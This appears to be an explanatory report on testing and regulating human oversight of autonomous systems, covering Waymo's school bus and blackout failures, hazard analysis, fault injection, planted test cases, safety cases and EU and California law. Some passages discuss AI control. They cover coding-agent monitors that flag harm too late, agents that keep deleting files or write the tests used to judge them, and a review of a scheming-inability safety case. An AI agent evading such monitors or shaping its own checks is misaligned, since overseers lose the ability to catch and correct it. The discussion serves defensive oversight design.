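Full suspension can strand people in an emergency. The blackout also disrupted San Francisco's trains, so some people needed a car more than usual, and a false alarm would have left them without one for no reason. Suspending service one district at a time limits that harm. The shift supervisor needs the authority to order this, because a decision that has to go up to the chief executive may come after the junctions have filled.

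## Test the whole arrangement, including the people

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars could cross junctions with failed traffic lights and its remote staff could answer the cars' requests, but the cars sent so many requests at once that some still blocked streets. A car tested alone would probably have passed, and so would a worker tested with a single request.

Waymo's school bus problem also came from parts that caused trouble only in combination. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo's release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a loading school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. Waymo says the older feature had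 never caused this before the release.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that a control loop can produce a loss even when every component in it works properly.

### Start with the commands

Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed, to look for such failures before testing. They list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control loop, showing who or what commands each part and what information comes back. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) gives four ways a command can be unsafe, and the analysts check every command in the loop for each one.

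| How the command is unsafe | Remote worker tells a robotaxi to proceed | Operator stops a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it | Children are still crossing | The agent has refunded a customer but not recorded it |
| Nobody gives it | The car blocks an ambulance | The agent keeps deleting files |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The bus has switched its lights back on | The harmful code is already live |
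| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The car applies the answer to the next bus | The agent restarts before anyone has fixed the fault |

The analysts then look for causes. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, lists the usual ones for a human operator: missing, late or unclear feedback, a wrong idea of what the machine is doing, and errors in procedures or instructions. Any of these could explain the wrong "No" in Austin, and each suggests a different test. For example, testers could blur the video to test the feedback, or reword the question to test the instructions.

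Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imagined AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. One dangerous command they found was a stop that comes too late because the alert sits in a queue or staff need permission to act on it. They also question a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that runs ten commands a minute would run 300.

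Monitors of this kind often score a session only after it ends, so the score may arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code. A test that checks only whether the monitor flags the session would pass even if the flag came too late. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, so their results are a list of things to test, not evidence about any real company.

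A hazard analysis is most useful when it leads to a rule that a program can enforce. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, analysed an agent that reschedules meetings. In their example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. Reading the calendar and sending an email are each harmless alone. The resulting rule stops private data from reaching the email tool unless the user confirms.

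Doshi and colleagues then searched a formal model of the system for leaks. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, but it covered only runs up to a fixed length. The researchers have not yet built the software that would enforce the rules. The rules also fail if someone labels a private appointment as public.

### Break parts of it on purpose

A simulation of the whole loop has to include how long staff take to answer, how often they are wrong, and how both change as the queue grows. Those figures should come from drills with real people. If engineers choose them by hand, as Qin and colleagues did for their robot's watcher, the results mostly reflect the engineers' assumptions.

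Engineers then cause faults deliberately (fault injection), first in simulation and later on a closed track or a copy of the live system. They should write down the correct response beforehand, so that nobody can decide afterwards that whatever happened was acceptable.

| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Freeze a camera image but keep updating its time stamp | The car detects the mismatch and slows down |
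| Cut the connection while a car waits for an answer | The car doesn't treat silence as permission |
| Have a remote worker give a wrong answer | The car checks its own cameras and stays put |
| Make the action gate's output unreadable | The gate blocks the call |
| Revoke an agent's credentials halfway through a task | Its jobs on other machines stop too |

A mathematical proof can show which faults to inject, because every proof depends on assumptions that a test can break. Slagel and colleagues give the example of a drone that dodges an oncoming one. The time between its monitor's checks must be less than √(2*D*/*A*), where *D* is the required clearance and *A* is the sideways acceleration. If *D* is 10 metres and *A* is 5 m/s², the limit is two seconds. The proof doesn't cover a computer that is too overloaded to meet this limit, so engineers should overload the computer and measure the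 longest gap between checks.

Faults also need testing in combination. Twenty faults make 190 pairs, so it makes sense to start with pairs that could share a cause, such as a power cut that turns off the traffic lights and slows the mobile network.

### Plant dangerous cases among routine ones

The people overseeing a system need to be tested too, because a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but showing whether anyone presses it in time requires an experiment. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while testers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly.

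A company can run such an experiment during normal work:

1. Collect dangerous cases from the hazard analysis and past incidents, along with harmless ones that look similar.
2. Insert them into the ordinary queue, and make sure the answers can't reach a real car or database.
3. Record each answer, how long it took, the hour of the shift and the recent workload.
4. Tell the worker afterwards which case was planted and what the right answer was.

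Staff should know that the company runs these tests, but not when. The tests need harmless cases because a worker who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise expects oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces, as well as those from the AI.

Suppose 20 remote workers each receive one planted danger per shift, among about 400 ordinary requests. After five days the company has 100 results. If staff caught 90 of them, the true catch rate probably lies between 83% and 94%, but the company can't tell from this whether people get worse as they tire. If 25 of the cases came in the last two hours of a shift and staff caught 22, the range for those hours is 70% to 96%. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%, the company needs about 200 cases early in the shift and 200 late, which would take 20 days.

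Planting a danger in every tenth request would produce enough cases within a day, but people look harder when problems are common, so the test would overstate how often they catch dangers. Anthropic's August 2026 study of approval prompts used only one dangerous command per session. Few catch rates are available from real operations, and robotaxi companies don't routinely publish theirs by hour or workload.

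The centre should also rehearse a surge by replaying requests at several times the normal rate, with some planted dangers among them. It should measure speed and accuracy together, because staff who cut their answers from 30 seconds to ten may have stopped looking at the video. The drill should test whether the shift supervisor suspends service at the agreed trigger.

For routine work, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases where people agreed with the machine. Companies tend to examine disagreements because those cause delays, while careless approvals usually go unnoticed. The book also advises against throughput targets that penalise staff for overriding the system. A drill won't detect that pressure if workers know drill cases don't count towards their targets.

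### What 300 clean trials can show

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 100, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that sees 300 clean trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 100. It can't claim anything better. The general rule is:

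highest failure rate consistent with *n* clean trials ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

| Clean trials | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

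If one trial fails, the team needs about 475 trials instead of 300 to support a failure rate of 1 in 100. Deciding the number of trials in advance also matters, because a team that keeps testing until it gets 300 passes in a row will eventually get them.

The medical guide also includes a check on how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If observers notice only half of all failures, 300 apparently clean trials support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 50. Trials also often lack independence. Replaying one junction 300 times mostly tests that junction, and 300 planted cases answered by three people reveal little about the other 17.

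### When the software changes

The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. The agency reasoned that, with so many miles, similar incidents had probably happened before. But if Waymo's recall report is right, the fault appeared only with the August release, so the 100 million miles were no evidence about it. Koopman had raised this possibility, pointing out that different software would have driven the earlier miles.

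A limited release puts a new version in a few cars first. This limits the damage from a fault but can easily miss a rare one. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 1,500 encounters with a loading bus, and the whole fleet has 3,000 encounters a week. Over four weeks, a release to 5% of the fleet would have 600 encounters and only a 33% chance of revealing the fault. The trial would be far more informative if those cars, with safety drivers on board, were sent past schools at the start and end of the school day.

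Waymo deployed the August release broadly in mid-September. The first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past it. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October, 38 days after that event, a company committee decided to issue a fix. The fix had reached every car by 17 November, 56 days after the event. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. Field monitoring picked up the first event, but eight weeks is a long time to take to fix a fault that can make cars pass school buses.

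Waymo tested the fix before releasing it in stages. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In January, a car stopped for a bus, asked a remote worker and drove on after the wrong answer that NTSB describes. The recall report describes changes to the car's behaviour but none to the question it asks the remote worker. A drill with a loading bus and a deliberately wrong answer might have exposed that weakness, although the cause of the January incident is still under investigation.

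Some old evidence can still be used after an update, since most of the system may be unchanged. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods for doing this when engineers can justify believing that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. They can then release the software in stages, using a cautious estimate of future failures to limit each stage. Operation without failures at one stage supports a larger release at the next. The weak point is that the update may not be an improvement, as was the case for school buses in August 2025.

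Evidence also becomes less reliable when conditions change, such as when a fleet enters a new city or each worker gets more cars. For coding agents, Carlucci and colleagues warn that replacing the model can leave monitors tuned to the old model's behaviour. They also warn that the agent can gradually write more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge its work. A systematic error by the agent can then become part of the standard. Keeping a set of tests that the agent can neither read nor edit would help.

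### Write the safety argument down, then attack it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is a worked model. It asks for explicit claims, the reasoning and evidence behind them, independent assessment, and measures that show whether the claims still hold in service. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark. Part of a safety case for a robotaxi near schools might look like this:

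| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a loading bus | Tests with different buses, angles and light | A missed bus |
| It stays stopped until the signals end | Simulation of each release with all features on | A car that moves off early |
| One wrong remote answer can't release it | Drills with deliberate wrong answers | A car that obeys one |
| Staff recognise a loading bus | Planted clips, by hour and workload | A catch rate below the agreed limit |

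The last column helps prevent a case from including only favourable evidence. For example, Waymo's statement that no collisions had occurred is relevant, but it doesn't support a claim that the cars obey school bus signals.

Unstated assumptions can be harder to spot. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). The reviewers found that the argument relied on human oversight without specifying what the overseers would do. The argument also compared AI systems with human employees, who work more slowly, produce less for others to check and are less likely to all make the same mistake at once. DeepMind had already identified some related weaknesses.

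The reviewers also objected to relying on product tests alone, because an evaluation describes a model only as it was when tested. Aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the organisation and its processes. For a robotaxi company, that evidence could show who approved the last update, what they knew, and whether they could have refused it.

A sound safety case becomes misleading if nobody revisits it. Each claim should have an owner and a list of changes that require reviewing it again, including a software release, a new city and a change in staffing.

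### Watch several measures in service

Any single measure can improve while safety gets worse, so each one needs another to check it.

| Measure | How people can game or misread it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | It falls when tired staff stop intervening | Catch rate on planted cases |
| Near misses | It falls when fewer people look or report | Outside cameras and complaints |
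| Time to answer | It falls when staff guess, and an average hides long waits | Wrong answers and the slowest 1% |
| False alarms | It falls when engineers loosen the alarm | Planted dangers that the alarm misses |
| Time to detect and stop | It looks short if the clock starts at the alert | Drills timed from the first harmful action |

The school bus figures are easy to misread. CBS News reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, while Waymo referred to "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States". Dividing the violations by the encounters would give far too low a rate, because the violations come from one city and the encounters from the whole country. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car.

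Waymo told NHTSA, in reply to a November 2026 query, that it had received no citations since March, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That is encouraging, but schools close for part of that period, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. To apply the rule of three, an outsider would need to know how many loading buses the cars met where someone could have recorded a violation. If the number were 3,000, the clean record would support a violation rate no higher than about 1 in 1,000.

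Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies using coding agents also track the volume of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to permission rules. They worry that several safeguards could weaken together for sensible reasons. Managers grant exceptions to save time, engineers remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers get more code but no extra hours. Before removing such an alarm, engineers should plant a case that ought to trigger it, because the alarm may be broken.

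Each measure also needs a limit and a person with the power to act when the system crosses it. In public documents from AI developers, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand an agent's use before an audit, but none that could reduce it. The companies may have someone internally who can reduce it. An auditor can find out by asking who would cut back the system tonight if the catch rate fell below its limit, and then calling that person.

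## Meet the legal duties and assign responsibility

A company needs someone with the power to cut back a system whether or not the law demands it. Several laws now require this or soon will, but they start at different times and cover less than their titles suggest. This is the position in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, oversight of high-risk systems | Law, but these duties don't apply yet | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products |
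| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, but most of it doesn't apply yet | 20 January 2027 |
| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | The European Commission still has to adopt them | By 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Voluntary standard | Published in 2025 |
| UN Regulation No. 185, automated driving | Proposed | End of January 2027 at the earliest |
| California's rules on driverless vehicles | Law | 28 April 2026, with some parts later |
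| US federal standard for remote staff | Apparently none | – |

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is mainly about the provider. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

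- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell workers before it uses such a system at their workplace.

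Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also confirms that a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A product that gets frequent software updates probably can't rely on this exception for long, but a stable one could avoid the duties for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

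### Robots, cars and coding agents mostly fall outside it

The Omnibus moved machinery into the part of the Act's product list that already contained the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to that part, and Articles 14 and 26 aren't among them, so neither article directly covers a factory robot or a robotaxi as a product. The two articles usually don't cover a coding agent either, because writing software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

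How a company uses a system can change this. If a factory's AI planner also evaluates workers' performance or assigns them tasks based on their individual behaviour, it comes under the list's entry on employment, and both articles apply from December 2027. The same applies to an agent that a company uses to rate its programmers. The list also includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity.

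For machinery, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14, the Act's other design rules, and its provisions on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The Commission doesn't have to reflect Article 26, so the new rules may require a robot arm that people can oversee without requiring the factory to give anyone the training and authority to do it. General workplace-safety law partly fills this gap by obliging employers to provide safe equipment and train people to use it, though it wasn't written with automation bias in mind.

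Even then, the new requirements will cover only high-risk AI. A component counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine needs an independent assessment. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for optimisation or convenience isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A planner that chooses the order in which a robot arm picks up parts may therefore fall outside these requirements, provided a separate controller keeps people safe whatever the planner commands. A planner that decides when the arm may move near a person would be much harder to exclude. Keeping AI out of the safety function simplifies the legal position and is usually good engineering.

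### The Machinery Regulation and ISO 10218

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, sets requirements for machines whose control systems have "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. If self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it. People could disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers a planner that stops learning before delivery, so an integrator should settle this with the assessor early.

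ISO 10218 covers much of the practical engineering. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that combine an arm with its gripper, fences, sensors and software into a working cell. The 2025 edition brings in earlier guidance on contact between people and robots, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It also treats collaboration with people as a property of the whole application, since an arm that moves gently enough to touch someone is still dangerous if it is holding a knife.

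ISO can't require anyone to follow the standard, but a contract or national law can. In the EU, a machine built to a standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. A buyer should check whether the listing refers to the 2025 edition and which requirements it covers. A certificate for the arm alone doesn't cover the finished cell.

### California's rules for remote staff

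Of the rules in the table, California's are the most specific about remote staff. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the rules distinguish remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the vehicle information, advice or revised goals. Under these definitions, most of Waymo's remote staff would be assistants, but one who used the company's 2 mph tool to move a car might count as a driver.

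Both kinds of worker need training and a valid driving licence, and must be able to immobilise the vehicle. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, so the rules don't resolve the Senate inquiry's objection to remote staff abroad. The Assembly's paper also says that "remote operators" must have held a licence for three years, but doesn't make clear whether that term includes assistants.

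Since 1 July 2026, autonomous vehicle companies in California have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and have someone on the line who knows the vehicle's situation. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo left one city dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes from receiving the message to direct their cars to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

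These limits are easy to audit, but they cover emergency services. The Assembly's paper mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer or how many cars one assistant may serve. The new reports on immobilised vehicles have a similar gap. They cover a stop in a traffic lane only if someone then retrieves the car or drives it, on the spot or remotely, so a car that waits ten minutes for advice and then drives on doesn't count. By Waymo's figures, only about 4% of the long stops during the blackout would have counted. The Public Utilities Commission, which collected those figures, keeps its own requirements for robotaxis, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out.

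California's DMV can now limit a company's fleet size and where, when and in what weather its cars operate, without suspending its whole permit. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, but the California State Assembly says that the notice carries no specified penalty and that the company itself has to forward it to the DMV.

The rules also require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a company can deploy ordinary cars. If testing covers 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one such failure per 17,000 miles. That is weak evidence about rare, serious crashes, so assessing their risk depends heavily on the safety case that the DMV also requires.

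### The UN regulation and the United States

In June 2026 a UN forum approved common rules for automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The vote didn't bring Regulation No. 185 into force. A notice dated 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives the countries in the agreement six months to object. The regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object, and it won't bind a country that has objected or declined to apply it.

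The regulation relies more on a company's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group told delegates in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Its provisions on remote staff are less developed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a proposal that the next version distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. According to the proposal, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. Until the drafters make these distinctions, two companies could describe the same job differently when they apply for approval.

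The United States belongs to a parallel UN agreement with its own technical regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says this regulation also emphasises the safety case. A country that votes for the regulation must consider it through its own rule-making process but doesn't have to adopt it.

At the federal level, companies must report crashes to NHTSA, which can also investigate defects and seek recalls, but no vehicle safety standard appears to cover remote staff. Senator Markey said in March that he was preparing a bill. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an NHTSA paper dated 9 October whose possible chapters include remote assistance and operational oversight, but these impose no duties.

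### Divide the duties for one robot cell

Suppose a factory in the EU buys a robot cell in which an AI planner decides how an arm picks up and places parts. One company made the planner, and an integrator combined it with the arm and a separate safety controller. The division of responsibility below is workable and is based partly on law and partly on what each party can control.

| Duty | Planner's developer | Integrator | Factory | Individual operator |
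|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | States where the planner is unreliable | Sets speed, force and space limits in the safety controller | Chooses tasks within those limits | Works within them and can't change them |
| Keep logs | Model versions and test results | Risk assessment and safety software versions | Planner commands, stops and overrides | Notes anything unusual |
| Stop the system | Withdraws a faulty version | Tells every affected customer to stop | Suspends the cell | Stops the arm at any time, without permission |
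| Report an accident | Tells the integrator about related faults | Informs the product-safety authority if the cell is dangerous | Reports the injury under national law and tells the integrator | Tells the supervisor |

Under machinery law, the integrator normally counts as the manufacturer of the finished cell, even though other companies made its parts. The factory can take on a manufacturer's duties by accident if it makes a "substantial modification". Raising the arm's speed limit may qualify if the integrator didn't plan for the change and it creates a new hazard. The contract should therefore state who reassesses the cell after each change, including updates to the planner.

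The European Union's changes to Article 25 of the AI Act offer a useful model for that contract. When another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider generally has to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. Article 25 doesn't apply to this cell, but an integrator can't set sensible limits around the planner without knowing where it fails.

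Suppose an update makes the planner choose shorter paths, and the arm hits a technician who is clearing a jam. The factory stops the cell, saves the logs and reports the injury. The integrator investigates why the safety controller allowed the movement and whether other customers have the same settings. The developer compares the new planner with the old one. If the developer's server deletes the planner's commands after 30 days, nobody may be able to tell whether the planner or the controller was at fault, so the parties need to agree before the first shift how long to keep records. They also need one person at the factory who can order the integrator and developer to preserve evidence.

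If the cell's AI counts as high-risk, its manufacturer should have a duty to report serious incidents from August 2028, modelled on Article 73 of the AI Act, which generally gives providers up to 15 days to report. The EU's new product liability rules cover software in products sold after 9 December 2026, so the technician could also claim compensation from the planner's developer. The technician would have to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless.

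### When a required overseer can't oversee

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. He also argues that requiring oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge of the system, without having to justify using the system at all.

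The experiments on approval prompts support his first objection for at least one kind of oversight. A company could give a reviewer a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, and the reviewer could still miss most of the dangerous commands. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify a catch rate or a test. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found that an earlier draft said little about what overseers must actually do. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says there is no evidence that oversight works. That claim is too broad, because people given better evidence approved fewer unsafe requests, but it is fair to ask a company for evidence about its own arrangement.

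His second objection is harder to answer with better training. If a cell's planner behaves unpredictably near people, training the operator well doesn't make it suitable for work there. Somebody has to be able to conclude that the factory shouldn't use it near people.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when such a system fails, a human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

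The Uber crash in Tempe fits her description only in part. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Holding the operator partly responsible was reasonable, since she had been watching television, but the criminal case didn't address Uber's failings, such as switching off the car's factory braking.

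A company can make someone responsible for an accident they have no way to prevent. Suppose a factory's manual makes the operator of a robot cell "responsible for preventing contact" while an arm moves at 1.5 metres per second half a metre from a colleague. The arm would reach the colleague in a third of a second, before anyone could press a button. The manual's wording lets the company blame the operator but doesn't protect the colleague. Before assigning a duty to a person, the company should check that the person will have the information, time and authority to carry it out. If they won't, the duty belongs to whoever can limit the arm's speed or keep people out of the cell.

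### What the law can demand instead

Legislators can require more than a token overseer. Article 26 already requires overseers to have training and authority. Article 14 goes further for one use, remote biometric identification, by requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Laws can also set numerical limits, such as California's 30-second limit for answering, although a company can answer in time and still give bad advice.

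Proof that the overseers catch dangerous errors is still missing. Green proposes a similar requirement for government agencies, which would have to justify their use of an algorithm, support any planned oversight with empirical evidence, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the system. For a private factory, a regulator could ask for the results of drills and planted test cases, the time operators need to understand a stop, and records showing that managers didn't penalise people for stopping production. Many companies have no such evidence ready. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisation chart.

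Such evidence would cost money, and a small factory would struggle to collect enough planted cases to measure a catch rate precisely. The integrator could run shared tests for all its customers, leaving each factory to check its own staffing and shift patterns. If trained people with a good interface still miss too many dangerous movements, the regulator should require the factory to add a safeguard that doesn't depend on people, or to stop using the planner for that job.
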